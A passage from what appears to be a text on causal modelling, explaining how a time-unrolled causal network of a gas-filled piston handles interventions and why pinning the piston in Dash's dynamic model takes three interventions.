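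A network unrolled over time avoids most of these difficulties. Its equations describe the forces and the gas law directly, its roots are the starting values and outside influences, and it gives the right answer for both the pins and the platform. But it doesn't meet condition 1 literally, because velocity determines the next height by definition, and nobody can change or remove a definition. Pinning the piston in Dash's dynamic model therefore requires three interventions, which fix the height and set the velocity and acceleration to zero.
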